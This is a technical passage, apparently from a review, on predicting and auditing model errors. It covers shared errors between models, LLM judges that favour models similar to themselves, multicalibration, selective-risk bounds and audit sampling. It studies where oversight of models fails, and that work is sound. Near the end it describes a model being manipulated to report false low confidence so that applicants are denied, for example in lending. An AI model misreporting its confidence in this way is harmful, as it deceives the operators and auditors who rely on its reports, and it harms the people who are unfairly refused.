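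Both numbers matter to an operator who accepts an answer only if a second model gives the same one. Suppose the base model is right 80% of the time, and the second model agrees with 90% of those right answers but is also wrong on half of the questions the base model gets wrong. When both models are wrong, if they give the same answer a third of the time, the selective risk is 4.4%, and if they do so 60% of the time, it rises to 7.7%, with slightly higher coverage.

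Agreement above the random baseline is less surprising than it looks, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75% of failing models choose one wrong option, 15% another and 10% the third, two models that choose independently will agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper concludes from this that the models collectively know the answers, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

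Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also uses the models' probabilities:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that an answer drawn from one model's probabilities matches one drawn from the other's. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two independent models with the same average probability on the right option and the rest spread evenly over the wrong ones. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.76, their similarity is about 0.31.

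Goel and colleagues then used nine models as error predictors, having them judge whether the free-text answers of 39 others were right without access to the correct answers. The score a judge gave a model correlated with the judge's similarity to that model, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because capable judges are more similar to capable models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

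Kim and colleagues found a similar bias in their judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the mistake as right. Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when comparing only those from different developers. If this trend continues, the hardest errors to find will also be the ones a second model is most likely to repeat.

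### Is it only that some questions are hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this similarity is real. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. They object that a baseline built only from the models' accuracies treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each model is right 75% of the time overall, so the baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions, but both will be wrong on 10.25%.

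Jo and colleagues therefore used a model from educational testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ),

where θ is the model's ability, d sets how easy the question is, a sets how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. They checked whether the models' remaining errors were still correlated. On the Helm and HuggingFace data, adding question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some became slightly negative.

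This baseline has the opposite weakness, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' mistakes, so a mistake that all of them share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared uncorrelated, but a correlation emerged as they added other companies' models to the analysis. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden properties per question can explain any pattern of shared errors while treating the models as independent. They conclude that the Helm data can't settle whether any of the error is genuinely shared. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the models form two clusters that match their developers and families rather than the subjects they are good at, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some genuinely shared error.

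The two explanations have opposite consequences for an error predictor. In the example with easy and hard questions, learning that the second model is wrong raises the base model's chance of error from 25% to 41%, whereas a shared misconception provides no such signal. A single correlation between two models' errors does not separate the two explanations.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on the models. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

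effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and disagreement among the human labellers explained only 6.8% of that shortfall.

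That may be weaker evidence of shared error beyond difficulty than it looks, because items that divide people aren't necessarily hard for language models. The most important result for rejection doesn't depend on any baseline. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. An operator who accepted only unanimous answers would still have a selective risk of 9%, at 32% coverage.

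### Where shared errors come from

Reading different features from the model's helps an error predictor only if the model's features cause the missed errors. CANARY and the two-model probes show that they sometimes do, since each found errors that the base model's own confidence had missed.

Training data can give two models the same misconception even if they have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers averaged 42% on the HuggingFace leaderboard, and that sharing a company or an architecture each raised it by about 7 percentage points. Most of the agreement therefore remains between models that share neither. Goel and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, a commercial decision model called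 Jev, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, and says its data can't separate them.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because they also corrupt the test. Suppose the base model is wrong on 35% of group C, but the people who labelled the pictures made the same mistake on most of these, so the recorded error rate is only 5%. An error predictor will learn that the base model is as reliable on C as on B. A test on pictures with the same kind of labels will appear to confirm this, whatever features the predictor reads. Only new labels from a more accurate source can reveal the problem.

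*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tried to measure how much bad labels contribute to shared error. It tested 15 models on rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so the bad labels that the audit could detect were not the main cause. Kohli's judges may be a different case. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were wrong answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that label. The judges may share a bias, or they may use the word differently from the people who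 set the reference labels.

The remaining source of missed errors is a lack of labelled errors of the right kind. A predictor fitted to mistakes on daytime photographs has no evidence about how often the base model fails at night, even if the features it reads perfectly distinguish night from day. Tan and colleagues trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on self-consistent errors from the same set and from another. In seven of eight comparisons, the probe did worse on the set it wasn't trained on. For Mistral-12B on general-knowledge questions, its AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.693, and adding a second model's features raised it to 0.787.

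CANARY needs no labelled errors from the new inputs, because it only measures how unusual a picture is for its predicted class. But almost every picture in ImageNet-A is difficult, and being unusual no longer separates wrong answers from right ones. For ResNet-50, the model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, and CANARY raised the AUROC to 0.556.

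## What checks the error predictor, and can the chain of checkers end?

An error predictor is also a learned estimate, so it makes mistakes too. It may rate an answer as safe when answers like it are nearly always wrong. An operator could train a third model to predict the error predictor's mistakes, and a fourth to check the third. If every checker needs another checker, the operator never finds out how far to trust the system.

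A chain of ten checkers can be reduced to a single error predictor with nine corrections. An error predictor's task always has two labels, right and wrong, even if the base model chooses among a thousand classes. With two labels, an operator can turn any fault that a third model finds in the error predictor into a corrected probability, so the third model becomes part of the error predictor. The same step applies to each later checker.

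The total avoidable error that these corrections can remove is also limited. In the four-group example, the model's own confidence has an avoidable squared error of 0.01125. An error predictor that only partly separates groups B and C, like the decision tree whose regions had accuracies of 0.89 and 0.71, removes about 0.004. A third model can then remove at most 0.0072, and a fourth can remove only what the third leaves. The gains have to shrink, but an operator who doesn't know how much avoidable error remains can't tell when to stop adding models.

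### Correcting until no test fails

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned repeated correction into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a probability of 0.5 for every input and a fixed collection of groups, such as all those a small decision tree can pick out. In each group, it compares the average prediction with the actual frequency. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the group by the difference and cuts the results off at 0 and 1. It repeats these checks until every group is within the tolerance.

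Since the groups overlap, correcting one can spoil another, and it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof tracks the average squared distance between the predictions s and the true probabilities q. If the predictions in a group are too low by d on average, raising each of them by d reduces the squared distance within the group by

average of (q − s)² − average of (q − s − d)² = 2d × d − d² = d².

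Correcting an error of size d in a group that makes up a share g of inputs therefore lowers the overall distance by g × d². The distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(g × d²) corrections. If every group contains at least 10% of inputs and the algorithm corrects only errors of at least 0.2, it stops within 250 corrections. This limit assumes the algorithm knows each group's true frequency. Estimating the frequencies from labels raises the limit by a constant factor.

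Gollakota and colleagues give a version for weight functions between −1 and 1. When a weight function detects a violation of size b, adding b times the weights to the predictions lowers the squared error by at least b². At most 1/b² such corrections are possible, which is 100 for b = 0.1 and 10,000 for b = 0.01.

Starting from a reasonable predictor shortens the process, because the number of rounds is then at most the avoidable error divided by b². For the model's own confidence in the four-group example and b = 0.01, the limit is 0.01125/0.0001, or 112 rounds. The actual number can be much smaller. Each round halves the 0.075 violation between B and C, so three rounds bring it below 0.01.

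These counts are for predictions that are right on average in every group. Multicalibration also requires this at each confidence level within a group, so the algorithm corrects smaller slices and makes less progress with each correction. With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups of at least 10%, the worst-case number of corrections rises from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100,000.

When the process ends, its guarantee covers only the chosen collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every conceivable group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. The collection can still be very large, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. A million groups need only about twice as many labels as a thousand.

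Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the algorithm has to search the whole collection for a group that fails. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a faster search is possible exactly when one can solve weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does clearly better. Researchers generally believe this problem is hard for rich classes, so a practical search may stop while faults remain.

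An apparent fault can also be due to chance. Suppose a predictor correctly gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, and an operator tests it on 1,000 separate groups of 100 labelled answers each. Chance alone will typically produce a group whose measured accuracy differs from 80% by about 13 percentage points. Adjusting the predictor to fit that group would make it worse. Repeatedly correcting a predictor and testing it on the same labels is especially risky, because earlier results determine which groups the algorithm tests next.

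Using fresh labels for every round would solve this but would require many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm can learn from each test. The algorithm submits a guess at a slice's accuracy and is told only that the guess is close enough, unless it is far off, in which case the algorithm receives an approximate figure. This method comes from data privacy research, where it keeps analysts from learning about individual records, and it is used here to keep the algorithm from fitting noise in individual labels.

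Even a flawless run of the algorithm covers only one population, the one that supplied the labelled examples.

### Measuring the accepted answers

An operator may only want to know how often the accepted answers are wrong. Counting errors on labelled examples can estimate that rate without a third model. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that works with any score, whatever its quality. The procedure needs a frozen classifier, a target error rate and a set of labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the score was fitted to.

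The procedure sorts the examples by score and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the accepted answers, m, and the errors among them, k. It then finds the largest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving for b in

P(at most k errors in m answers, if each is wrong with probability b) = δ,

where δ is the risk of a false guarantee that the operator will tolerate. If b is below the target, the procedure tries a more permissive threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. For example, 20 errors in 1,000 accepted answers give an upper bound of 2.9% at δ = 0.05.

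Each extra threshold tried raises the chance that one looks good by luck, so the procedure divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. It searches by repeatedly halving the range, so it tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 examples. An operator who tries several error predictors on the same labels must also divide δ by the number of predictors. With 20 predictors, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the upper bound on the error rate for 20 errors in 1,000 answers rises from 2.9% to 3.6%.

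Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate, using the network's own confidence as the score. They set the threshold on about 5,000 pictures and tested it on another 5,000. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

They report an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence, which looks too low for their own formula. About 3,900 of the pictures used to set the threshold passed it, and the classifier got about 31 of those wrong. For these counts and 13 thresholds, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A bound of 0.99% would hold with only about 88% confidence, even for a single threshold chosen in advance. The procedure is sound, but guaranteeing 1% at 99.9% confidence would have required accepting fewer pictures.

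A bad score lowers coverage but does not break the guarantee. With a random score in the four-group example, no threshold would bring the error rate below 21.25%, so the operator would learn that the score is useless before relying on it.

However, the guarantee covers only the average accepted answer, so some kinds of answer can be wrong more often. If the operator accepts groups A, B and C, the selective risk is 15%, even though 35% of the answers in C are wrong. To bound the error rate for C separately, the operator needs to know that C exists and have enough labelled examples from it.

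### Why ordinary labels can't teach a model its own ignorance

Instead of adding a third model, a developer could try to build an error predictor that also estimates the uncertainty in its own probability. For inputs with a score of 0.80, it might output a spread of 0.15 if half of them have a true probability of 0.95 and half 0.65, and a spread of zero if all of them have a true probability of 0.80. Researchers call uncertainty about the true probability *epistemic* and the randomness that remains once that probability is known *aleatoric*.

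Several published methods train a network to output a whole distribution over probabilities, using ordinary examples with one label each. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why a common version of this fails. It penalises the network by the average loss over the probabilities in its distribution. Let t be a possible value for a coin's chance of heads and y the outcome of a toss. With squared loss, the penalty is

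average of (y − t)² = (y − average of t)² + variance of t.

The network can always lower this penalty by reducing the variance to zero, which means predicting with complete certainty. After three heads in four tosses, the penalty is lowest when the network predicts with complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.75, just as it would be after 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. Some other losses are lowest when the network predicts with certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though one toss landed tails.

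Developers can prevent this by penalizing moves away from a starting distribution, called a prior. With a suitable loss, this gives ordinary Bayesian inference, which does become more certain as data accumulate. But the amount of doubt then depends partly on the prior the developer chose. Bengs and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness is hard to avoid, because epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data. Two models that learn from the same tosses can reasonably differ in how unsure they are if one started with more possibilities open.

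Using disagreement within an ensemble to estimate error doesn't require a prior for each prediction, but it assumes that the networks will disagree where they are wrong. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) fitted an ensemble to a large artificial dataset whose true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low even where the networks failed to follow the rapid changes, because they all had the same limitation and therefore agreed.

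### Two labels for the same input

Repeated labels can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a model that gives each X-ray in a set a 50% chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which are which.

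| | One label per scan | Two independent labels per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan is ambiguous | "cast" for half | the labels differ for half of the scans |
| Every scan is clear | "cast" for half | the labels never differ |

When each scan appears only once and has one label, the two situations produce the same data, so no training method can tell them apart without further assumptions. A second doctor's independent opinion is enough to distinguish them.

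The same idea gives a way to measure how much any further checker could gain. Suppose two people independently label an input. Let y₁ be 1 if the base model's answer matches the first person's label and 0 if it doesn't, and define y₂ in the same way for the second person. At a given input, y₁ − s and y₂ − s each average q − s, and since the labels are independent, their product averages the square of that. Therefore

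average of (y₁ − s)(y₂ − s) = average of (q − s)².

The right-hand side is all the avoidable squared error of the score s. A single label gives only the average of (y₁ − s)², which also includes the noise. Two labels are enough to measure the avoidable error in full, whereas the decision tree of Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave only a lower bound on the grouping loss.

An operator can apply this test to the error predictor and stop adding checkers once the result is close enough to zero. The obstacle is the number of labels the test requires. For the model's own confidence in the four-group example, 1,000 inputs with two labels each would give an estimate of 0.01125 with a standard error of about 0.0056. Showing that a nearly perfect error predictor has less than 0.001 left to gain would take about 77,000 such inputs.

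Johnson and colleagues use pairs of labels to estimate the uncertainty for each input. They train a model to predict the first label, and then the second label after seeing the first. If the model already has the right probability, seeing the first label doesn't help. If it has merged inputs with different probabilities, the first label gives a hint about which kind of input this is, and a well-trained model will use the hint. They call this cheating and measure the uncertainty as

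P(y) × [P(second label is y, given that the first was y) − P(y)].

For an error predictor that can't tell B from C, the probability that an answer is right is 0.80. The chance that two labels both mark it as right is (0.95² + 0.65²)/2 = 0.6625, so the probability after seeing one favourable label is 0.6625/0.80 ≈ 0.828. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.028 ≈ 0.0225, which is the variance of the true probability between B and C. Its square root, 0.15, is the predictor's typical error.

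They prove that a model calibrated at predicting pairs also estimates this variance correctly, on average over the inputs it treats alike. In their tests on ambiguous photographs labeled by many people, the estimates were well calibrated and better than those of several established methods.

This doesn't contradict the argument of Bengs and colleagues, which concerns the belief a model ought to hold, for which the data contain no true value. The target here is the spread of true probabilities among inputs that a model treats alike. That spread has a true value, which can be estimated from pairs of labels.

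The pair predictor is also a learned model, so it needs checking too. An operator can test its calibration on held-out pairs, but checking how reliable its estimate of the spread is would take three or more labels per input. Ahdritz and colleagues describe an unending hierarchy of this kind, in which k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities (its average, spread, lopsidedness and so on). They also show that two labels per input are enough to separate noise from ignorance when uncertainty is measured with squared error, so an operator who cares about squared error can stop at the second level.

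Their method for adding such estimates to an existing model needs more examples as the number of possible label combinations grows. With two labels per input, a classifier with 1,000 labels has a million combinations, while an error predictor has four because it only has to distinguish right from wrong.

Knowing the spread doesn't improve rejection decisions when the loss from rejecting an answer is fixed. If the system can't separate B from C, accepting one of these answers has an expected loss of 0.20, whether every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong or the chances are 5% and 35%. Knowing the spread does help identify where a better error predictor, or more information about the input, would be worth obtaining.

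The method also needs more than one independent label for the same input. Two doctors can give separate opinions on a scan, but a patient's health outcome happens only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues note. If the second doctor copies the first one's label, the labels never differ, and ambiguous scans look like clear ones that the model failed to understand.

### Predicting only the avoidable error

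Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) try to estimate a model's ignorance with an ordinary error predictor. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), trains a second model to predict the first model's loss at each input and then subtracts an estimate of the noise. The remainder is the *excess risk*, the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, excess risk includes errors caused by a model being too simple.

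The subtraction matters when deciding where to collect more data. In the four-group example, the squared loss of the model's own confidence is 0.25 in group C and 0.24 in group D, so a plain loss predictor rates them as about equally bad. The noise is 0.2275 in C and 0.24 in D, which leaves an excess of 0.0225 in C and none in D, so more training data could help only in C. But if the noise estimate for C were 10% too high, it would hide the whole excess. Without a noise estimate, DEUP gives only an upper limit on the excess. Repeated labels are the most direct source of such an estimate.

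Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for systems that choose their own training data. In such a system, when the base model makes a large mistake and then trains on the correct answer, the mistake largely disappears and the error predictor's record of it is out of date. They therefore also give the error predictor the density of training examples around each input and the variance of the base model's predictions there. The predictor can then learn, for example, that errors are large where examples are sparse, and apply that relation to the retrained model.

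In a toy example, a Gaussian process (a model that fits a curve and draws an error band around it) learned from points at both ends of an interval. In the middle, the true curve lay far outside its error band. After five more points were added, a second Gaussian process had an error band of almost zero everywhere, so it gave no reason to explore the middle further. DEUP learned from the first model's actual errors how much its band had understated them, and its estimates still indicated that the middle needed exploring.

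DEUP could learn this only because it had labelled points that showed the first model's errors. In a region without labels, its estimate depends on the relation between density and error staying the same. That relation can fail in either direction. The 20 huskies that the network couldn't tell from wolves lie in a dense region where the base model is still wrong. A new camera may produce pictures that look unfamiliar but are easy to classify. The density estimate is also a model that somebody has to check, and that check requires labels too.

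### Checking answers the system accepts

Many systems collect labels only for the cases they refer to a person. Suppose a hospital uses the four-group model's own confidence to choose which scans doctors label. Of 10,000 scans, it sends them the 2,500 in group D. The model also makes 875 errors in group C, but the hospital doesn't record them because nobody reads those scans. Retraining the error predictor on the doctors' labels will improve its predictions for D but give it no information about C. To learn about confident mistakes, the hospital also has to send doctors a random sample of the accepted scans.

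Some accepted answers may be wrong even if random checks find no errors. If a share b of accepted answers is wrong, n random checks find no error with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on b of about 3/n at 95% confidence, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3. This is Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula for zero errors and a single threshold. Showing that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong takes about 300 checks, and showing that fewer than 0.1% are takes about 3,000.

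| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 checks | After 1,000 checks | After 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

An operator should plan to check more answers than the minimum. If the true error rate is 0.5%, an audit of 300 answers has only about a 22% chance of finding no errors, so most audits of that size would fail to confirm the 1% limit even though the system meets it. An audit of 2,000 answers would confirm the limit about four times in five.

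Small blind spots are harder to find. Suppose 0.1% of accepted answers come from a kind of input that the model always gets wrong. An audit of 300 answers has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Bounding the error rate in each of 20 known groups takes about 300 checks per group, or about 600 if all 20 bounds have to hold together with 95% confidence. The joint bounds therefore take about 12,000 checks in total, and they still don't cover groups that nobody thought of.

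Operators can direct more checks to suspicious answers without biasing their estimate of the total number of errors. They might check 20% of accepted answers whose inputs are unusual and 1% of the rest, then count each error found in the first group as 5 errors and each error found in the second as 100. The estimate is right on average, provided every accepted answer has some chance of being checked. A rule that never checks the most confident answers would again miss any errors among them.

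Rejected answers also need checking, for a different reason: Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. A lender's model could report low confidence for creditworthy applicants from one district, so that the system never approves them automatically. Auditing accepted answers wouldn't reveal this, but comparing confidence with accuracy among the rejected ones would, because the model would be right far more often than its confidence implies. His defence combines such calibration checks with a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the model it claims.

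All these audits also inherit any mistakes in the checkers' own labels.

### When the inputs change

A bound from held-out examples can fail when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model is as reliable as before on every kind of input. Suppose the operator accepts groups A, B and C, and C becomes twice as common as either of the others, perhaps because more photographs now come from night cameras. The selective risk rises from 15% to 20%. The model's own confidence is also no longer calibrated, since answers with a confidence of 0.80 are now right only 75% of the time.

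An error predictor that separates B from C stays correct through this change, which is a practical reason for correcting a predictor in many groups. Let r be how many times more common an input is now than in the original data, and let y be 1 if the base model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the link between inputs and labels hasn't changed,

new average of (y − s) = old average of r × (y − s).

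The ratio r of an input's new frequency to its old one acts as a weight function. If no input has become more than R times as common, and the predictor's multicalibration tests included the weight r/R, its average error on the new inputs is at most R times its multicalibration error. With a multicalibration error of 0.01 and R = 5, the average error is at most 0.05. An operator therefore doesn't need to know in advance which change will happen, as long as the tests covered it.

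This protection doesn't cover cases with no examples in the original data. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, r is infinite for its scans, and neither the tests nor the held-out bound applies to them. The protection also fails if the same scan comes to mean something different, for example because a new disease produces the same shadows. In both cases, the error predictor's old labels contain no evidence of the new mistakes, so only new labels can reveal them.

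Random checks of live answers will eventually supply such labels, but only after some errors have got through. If an operator checks a random 1% of accepted answers, the model makes 100 new mistakes on average by the time a check catches one. This average is the same however rare the new kind of input is, but rarer inputs take longer to catch. In a system that accepts 10,000 answers a day, a new blind spot that affects 0.1% of them produces ten errors a day, so a check first catches one after ten days on average.

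The operator may not recognise the blind spot even then. If 1% of accepted answers were wrong before the change, the 100 daily checks were already finding about one error a day. One extra error every ten days wouldn't stand out, so the operator would notice the blind spot only by looking at what the wrong answers have in common.
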